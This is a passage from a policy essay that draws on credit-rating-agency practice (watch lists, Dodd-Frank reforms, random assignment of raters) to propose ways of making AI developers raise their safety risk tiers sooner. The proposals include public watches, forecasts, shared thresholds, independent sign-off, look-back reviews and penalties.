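S&P attaches probabilities to these warnings. According to *Use Of CreditWatch And Outlooks* (S&P Global Ratings, 2009), the agency normally puts a rating on its watch list when it sees at least an even chance of a change within 90 days, and finishes the review in that time. A negative outlook requires a one-in-three chance over a longer period, up to two years for investment-grade borrowers. If S&P is sure that a rating must change but unsure by how much, it changes the rating at once to its best current estimate and keeps it on watch.

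Investors react when a rating agency puts a country's bonds on watch for a possible downgrade. Binici and Hutchison (2018), in *Do credit rating agencies provide valuable information*, studied the price of insurance against default for 56 countries from 2004 to 2012. The price moved least after a downgrade if the country's bonds were already on watch, because investors had already reacted to most of the news when the watch began.

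A watch can also change the borrower's behaviour. *The Economics of Rating Watchlists* (Hirsch and Bannier, 2008) describes how S&P put the German energy company E.ON on watch in February 2006, then told it six months later what ratio of cash flow to debt it would need to keep an A rating. *The economic function of credit rating agencies* (Bannier and Hirsch, 2010) found that watch lists mainly improve the flow of information about strong borrowers, but press weak ones to limit their risk. An AI developer cannot easily make a model less capable, but a watch could press the developer to finish the safeguards.

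S&P's probabilities would be far too high for AI if developers applied them to the chance that a model is over a threshold. In the example, a watch triggered at a one-in-three chance would start after 6.4 months, and one triggered at one in two would start on the day the developer raised the tier anyway. A watch triggered at 5% would start after 1.9 months. The watch would also need to come with some safeguards, because investors can sell a bond that is on watch, but the public can't do much about a model.

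A developer could leave a model on watch to avoid a decision. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding on Astra, but Anthropic still had no firm finding on biological weapons nine months after it released Opus 4. Moody's reviews lasted 103 days on average. About 65% of its reviews for a possible downgrade ended in one, and about 25% ended with the rating confirmed. Hirsch and Bannier report that the share of bond issuers under review rose from an average of about 10% until 1998 to more than half between 2000 and 2004.

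An expiry date on each watch would prevent most of this. If the developer had not ruled out the danger after 90 days, the tier would rise by default. Outsiders could also count how many watches ended without an increase. A developer that starts watches when the probability of danger is low should end many of them without raising the tier, so a company whose watches always lead to an increase is probably starting them late.

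### Make the steps smaller

Rating agencies downgrade later when a downgrade costs the client more, and AI developers probably respond to cost in the same way. In the example, raising the tier costs the developer 50. If the cost were only 5, it would act when

100 × *p* > 5

which means at 5%, after about 1.9 months instead of 7.8.

The effect depends on why the cost fell. If the developer has already built the safeguards and can keep selling the model, the public gets full protection almost six months sooner. If the cost fell because the higher tier now requires almost nothing, the developer discloses the danger but does little to reduce it. This second possibility is the main weakness in Karnofsky's case for lighter consequences.

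Smaller steps are a compromise. Anthropic suggests that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible for automated research. Suppose the safeguards in the example have two parts. The first costs the developer 5 and prevents 30% of the harm, and the second costs 45 and prevents the rest. The developer adopts the first part when *p* exceeds about 17% (30 × *p* > 5) and the second when *p* exceeds about 64% (70 × *p* > 45).

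| | First part in place | Full safeguards in place |
|---|---|---|
| One large step | 7.8 months | 7.8 months |
| Two steps | 4.6 months | 9.0 months |

The first safeguards arrive about three months earlier, but the full set arrives more than a month later, because the developer has already dealt with the cheapest part and has less to gain from the rest. On these numbers, the two effects nearly cancel out. Introducing safeguards in steps helps most when the early ones prevent a lot of harm for their cost. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra may be an example, since it was fairly cheap and did not require a halt.

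More steps also mean more boundaries to argue about, and current tests are barely good enough for the existing ones. A developer could avoid some of these arguments by tying the early steps to something easy to observe, such as a score on a fixed test, and using expert judgement only for the last step.

### Count forecasts

Some dangers take months to show up in measurements, so a developer that waits for the measurements will raise the tier late. Anthropic already counts forecasts toward its threshold for automated research, and relied on them in November 2026.

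A forecast is most useful when safeguards take a long time to build. Suppose they take six months, and the developer's forecasts of when a model will cross a threshold are typically wrong by three months in either direction (one standard deviation). To have a 90% chance of being ready, it must start

6 + 1.28 × 3 = 9.8 months

before the date it thinks most likely. A developer that waits for an observation will be at least six months late with the safeguards, unless it stops work on the model in the meantime.

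*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes a narrower version. If a developer expects a model to reach the highest risk level before the next round of tests, it must put the safeguards in place or stop developing the model. This limits the forecast to a few months, which makes it easier to check. Anthropic's policy does not specify how far ahead its forecasts should extend.

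A forecast is easier to slant than a test result. Anthropic's policy allowed the company to act on its expectations in August but did not require it to.

Published forecasts would be harder to distort. Every quarter, a developer could state how likely it thinks it is to cross each threshold within six months and within a year. With four thresholds, that makes 32 forecasts a year, far more than its formal determinations. The forecasts would overlap, so they would not be 32 independent tests, but a developer that regularly gave a 10% chance to crossings that then happened would look careless or evasive. Checking the forecasts would still depend on someone recognising when a model had crossed a threshold, so they work best alongside outside checks.

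### Use the same thresholds everywhere

Each developer writes its own thresholds, so outsiders cannot compare one company's determinations with another's, and a company with a strict threshold may lose business to one with a loose threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum with a shared way of measuring it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

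For cyberattacks, they would set the minimum in terms of expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

and the harm that AI adds is the difference between this figure with AI and without it. To take invented numbers, 10,000 attempts a year that succeed 1% of the time and do $1 million of damage each cause $100 million of harm. If a model raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, the harm is $300 million, so AI has added $200 million. The method then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. If limiting it to vetted customers cuts the added harm to a quarter, the figure is $50 million.

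With a limit of $100 million, this model would exceed the limit if anyone could use it, but not if only vetted customers could. The calculation therefore measures something closer to overall risk than to a capability tier, and a developer could stay under the limit by making optimistic assumptions about its vetting.

The numbers are also very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they describe their other values as illustrative. They think a common minimum can work for cyberattacks at about the level of OpenAI's High tier, but not at Critical, which has no equivalent at Google or Anthropic. For biology, they found too little evidence to set a number. For automated research, they would set a measure of progress and a baseline trend, then test whether a new model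 breaks the trend. Agreeing on the baseline in advance would have removed part of the dispute over how much Anthropic's progress had sped up.

Financial regulators have had mixed experience with common standards. Ayobami points to stress tests, in which banks calculate how they would fare in a severe recession. American banks wrote their own scenarios until the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. The Federal Reserve then supplied the scenarios, though banks could still use their own models to calculate the results. The same law required the SEC to consider identical rating terms and similar economic assumptions for all rating agencies. SEC staff advised against this as too difficult and preferred to make agencies more open about their methods, according to Treasury & Risk's *No to Standard Ratings Terms* (2012).

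Common thresholds could also be wrong for every developer at once, and a minimum can easily become the level that everyone adopts. A shared test with separate thresholds would avoid some of these problems. If every developer ran the same simulated network attack and published the score, outsiders could at least see when two models with similar scores were in different tiers.

### Give the decision to someone else

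The most direct remedy for a conflict of interest is to take the decision away from the conflicted party. In 2010, the US Senate voted to do something like this for credit ratings. An amendment by Senator Al Franken would have created a board under the SEC to choose which agency rated complex bonds, such as those built from mortgages. According to HousingWire's *Dodd Bill Amendment Will Assign Credit Rating Agencies Deals*, firms would submit their products to the board, which would assign an agency at random. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, called it a "firewall" between issuers and agencies.

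The board was never created. CEPR's *NYT and WaPo Can't Find Out About Franken Amendment*, a commentary that supports the idea, blames Barney Frank, who chaired the House financial committee, for having the plan replaced by a study. Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the final law still required the SEC to create an assignment system unless it found a better alternative. U.S. Code's *Sec. 78o-8* lists questions the study had to answer, including how to set the agencies' fees and whether people would think the government was vouching for the ratings.

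The SEC delivered its report in December 2012, five months late. It compared the assignment system with two alternatives and recommended a roundtable, according to the law firm Orrick. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that staff wanted more research before the agency decided. The SEC held its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* on 14 May 2013, but issuers still choose and pay their agencies. Congress had made the board the default and set a deadline for the report but not for the decision, so the SEC could avoid the default by continuing to study the question.

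The trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat is good evidence that random assignment and central payment can work together, at least where someone can repeat the measurements. Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to fund AI auditors without fees from the companies they audit, including payment by insurers, a levy on the industry, or a pool run by a regulator. They don't choose among these because there is little evidence on which works best, but they recommend a body to oversee the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation.

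Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. For now it chooses its own reviewers, with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

An independent body would need as much access as the developer's own staff. American companies could once give credit rating agencies private information that they could not share selectively with investors. After Dodd-Frank ended this exemption, companies shared less bad news and downgrades became less timely, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017). An AI regulator that relied on published documents could easily be slower to raise a tier than a developer with a conflict of interest.

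Few people are qualified to do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of leading models. But the body would not have to do all the testing. The developer could raise a tier on its own, and only rule-outs would need the body's signature, so the body could not delay an increase. If it weighed all the harm in the example, it would refuse to sign a rule-out once the probability passed 2%. Even if it took three months to see the evidence, as some of METR's reviews nearly did, the probability would have reached only about 8%, still far below the developer's 50%.

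### Date the crossing afterwards

AI has no equivalent of a credit default to reveal that a tier was raised late, but a look-back review could partly fill the gap. Some months after each determination, reviewers would retest the developer's older models with the latest methods, read the internal records, and publish an estimate of when a model first crossed the threshold.

The Dodd-Frank Act already requires rating agencies to disclose how accurate their past ratings were, as Dimitrov, Palia and Tang explain in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*. The closest equivalent in AI to this review of past ratings is METR's finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its research threshold by July.

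Anthropic would not have to change much to do this regularly. It already reviews some past decisions in each Risk Report, such as whether it was reasonable to start using a model internally between reports. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but that review does not cover whether its conclusions were right. Neither review has to include an estimate of when a model crossed a threshold.

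How well this deters delay depends on the chance of exposure. If a delay earns a developer 30 in revenue and exposure would lose it a reputation worth 100, the chance of exposure has to be above 30% before the developer expects to lose more than it gains by delaying. One look-back might not make exposure that likely, but a developer that expects one after every determination has to worry that they will reveal a pattern of delay.

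Hindsight can make an honest company look bad. Users may discover a better way to prompt a model a year after its release, and a new test would then show that the model had been over the threshold all along, though nobody could have known. The review should therefore give both the date the model crossed the threshold and the date when the evidence then available should have persuaded a careful assessor that it had. Only the time after the second date counts as delay by the developer. Reviewers can estimate the second date only if the company keeps its old models, test results and drafts, so the rule would have to require this too.

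### Penalise late determinations

A fine can make up for the harm that a developer would otherwise leave to other people. Suppose the developer in the example expects to pay 400 if the model is over the threshold and it has not raised the tier. It now acts when

(100 + 400) × *p* > 50

which means at 10% instead of 50%. The delay falls from 7.8 months to about 3.4.

The 400 is an average fine that accounts for the chance of escaping punishment. If a regulator could prove only one late determination in ten, the fine would have to be 4,000, or four times the whole harm in the example. California's maximum fine is far too small for this. A look-back review and witnesses would both raise the chance of proof. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice if the public version gives a different impression.

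Rating agencies' response to heavier penalties shows why penalties should be set carefully. Dodd-Frank made it easier for investors to sue the agencies and for the SEC to punish them. Dimitrov and colleagues compared corporate bond ratings before and after the law, using data from 2006 to 2012 and allowing for differences in companies and the economy.

| | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Odds that a bond is rated junk | 1.19 times as high |
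| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times as high |
| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | 0.65%, down from 1.02% |
| Average fall in share price after a downgrade | 1.25%, down from 2.46% |

Ratings became harsher, and investors took downgrades less seriously, so prices reacted less to them. False warnings also increased, but this is weaker evidence than the price reactions because the study counts any junk rating as false if the bond does not default within a year, and most junk bonds survive any given year. The effects were largest in industries where Fitch had a small market share, because Moody's and S&P had the most reputation to protect there. In those industries, the odds of a false warning rose more than eightfold.

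Under Dodd-Frank, a rating agency could expect a lawsuit if a company it rated highly defaulted, but it was unlikely to be sued if a company it rated junk survived. The resulting caution hurt borrowers. Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* that low-rated companies borrowed and invested less after the law than similar companies without ratings.

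Other studies are more favourable. *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings* found that ratings became more informative after Dodd-Frank, except for the most complex assets. Cheng and Neamtiu, cited by Dimitrov and colleagues, had earlier found that downgrades became more timely and ratings more accurate after a 2002 US reform law. Pressure on raters can evidently improve ratings, but it may do less for AI risk tiers, because an AI model is probably more like a complex asset.

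AI developers are less likely than rating agencies to overreact, because a developer bears the losses from its own false alarms. The developer in the example loses 50 whenever it raises a tier, so even with a penalty of 400 it acts later than society would like. The expected penalty would have to exceed 2,400 before it acted below 2%.

A more serious danger is that developers stop testing for risks or stop publishing the results. Another part of Dodd-Frank made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings in the documents that companies file when they sell bonds. The agencies refused to let companies include their ratings, the market for asset-backed bonds froze, and the SEC suspended the rule for those bonds. A developer that feared large fines might likewise avoid tests that could produce incriminating results. Regulators could limit this by requiring a minimum set of tests and waiving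 the fine for a developer that promptly reports its own doubts.

### How the rules compare

The entries below are judgements based on the evidence above. The figures for delay come from the invented example.

| Rule | Effect on delay | False alarms | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default increase | Large: 7.8 months to 3 | More, especially where tests are weak | High; Anthropic has done it |
| Public watch | Earlier warning, at about 1.9 months; the tier itself may still be late | More, but cheap | High, if the watch expires |
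| Smaller steps | First safeguards sooner, full ones possibly later | More at the first step, each fairly cheap | High |
| Forecasts | Large where measurement or construction is slow | More, because forecasts are often wrong | Medium |
| Common thresholds | Indirect, by exposing outliers | Depends on where the minimum is | Medium for cyberattacks and research, low for biology |
| Independent body | Large: 7.8 months to about 3, with full access | Some, if the body fears blame | Low without new laws |
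| Look-back reviews | Small at first, larger as a record builds up | Few | Medium; needs stored models and records |
| Penalties | 7.8 months to 3.4 | More if they are large and one-sided | Low until someone can prove lateness |

Some of the rules depend on others. A default increase does little if the developer judges its own proof, so it needs a second signature on rule-outs. Penalties need a look-back review to establish the date. A company could adopt the default increase, the watch and the look-back review without waiting for a law or for its rivals.

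But a company can also drop rules it adopted on its own. Anthropic's board can approve a change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect. It could loosen a threshold just as a model was about to cross it. The other rules would be more believable if the company had to give notice, perhaps six months, of any change that makes a tier increase less likely. It would then have to commit to the change before it knew much about the models that would benefit.
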